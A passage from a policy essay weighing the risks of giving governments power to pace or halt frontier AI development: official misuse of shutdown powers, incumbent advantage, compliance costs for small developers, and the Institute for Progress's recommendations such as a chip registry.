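Other critics worry less about China than about how officials would use the power to control the pace of AI. Adam Thierer objects to the AI Kill Switch Act on the grounds that officials are more likely to misuse a shutdown power than to stop an attack with it, and the same objection applies here. To pace development, a government would have to know who is training what on which computers, and be able to make them stop. It could use the same powers to punish a company that had criticised it, or to extract a concession in an unrelated contract dispute. The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic shows that this concern is realistic.

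Large companies could misuse the system too. If a rule slows everyone at the frontier, the company that leads when it takes effect may stay ahead for as long as the rule lasts. Smaller developers would also find it harder than large ones to pay for lawyers and audits.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of the Institute for Progress report, Fist, Khan and colleagues support preparation but admit they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially if governments regulate badly.

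Congress could reduce the danger by publishing the thresholds, making each restriction expire and letting companies challenge it in court. It could also postpone deciding whether to create new powers to halt companies' research. Most of the institute's domestic recommendations would give officials better information, more staff and tested technology without granting such powers. Sceptics can support much of that, but those who distrust the government will still object to the institute's proposed registry of AI chips, because a later administration could use it to decide whom to stop.
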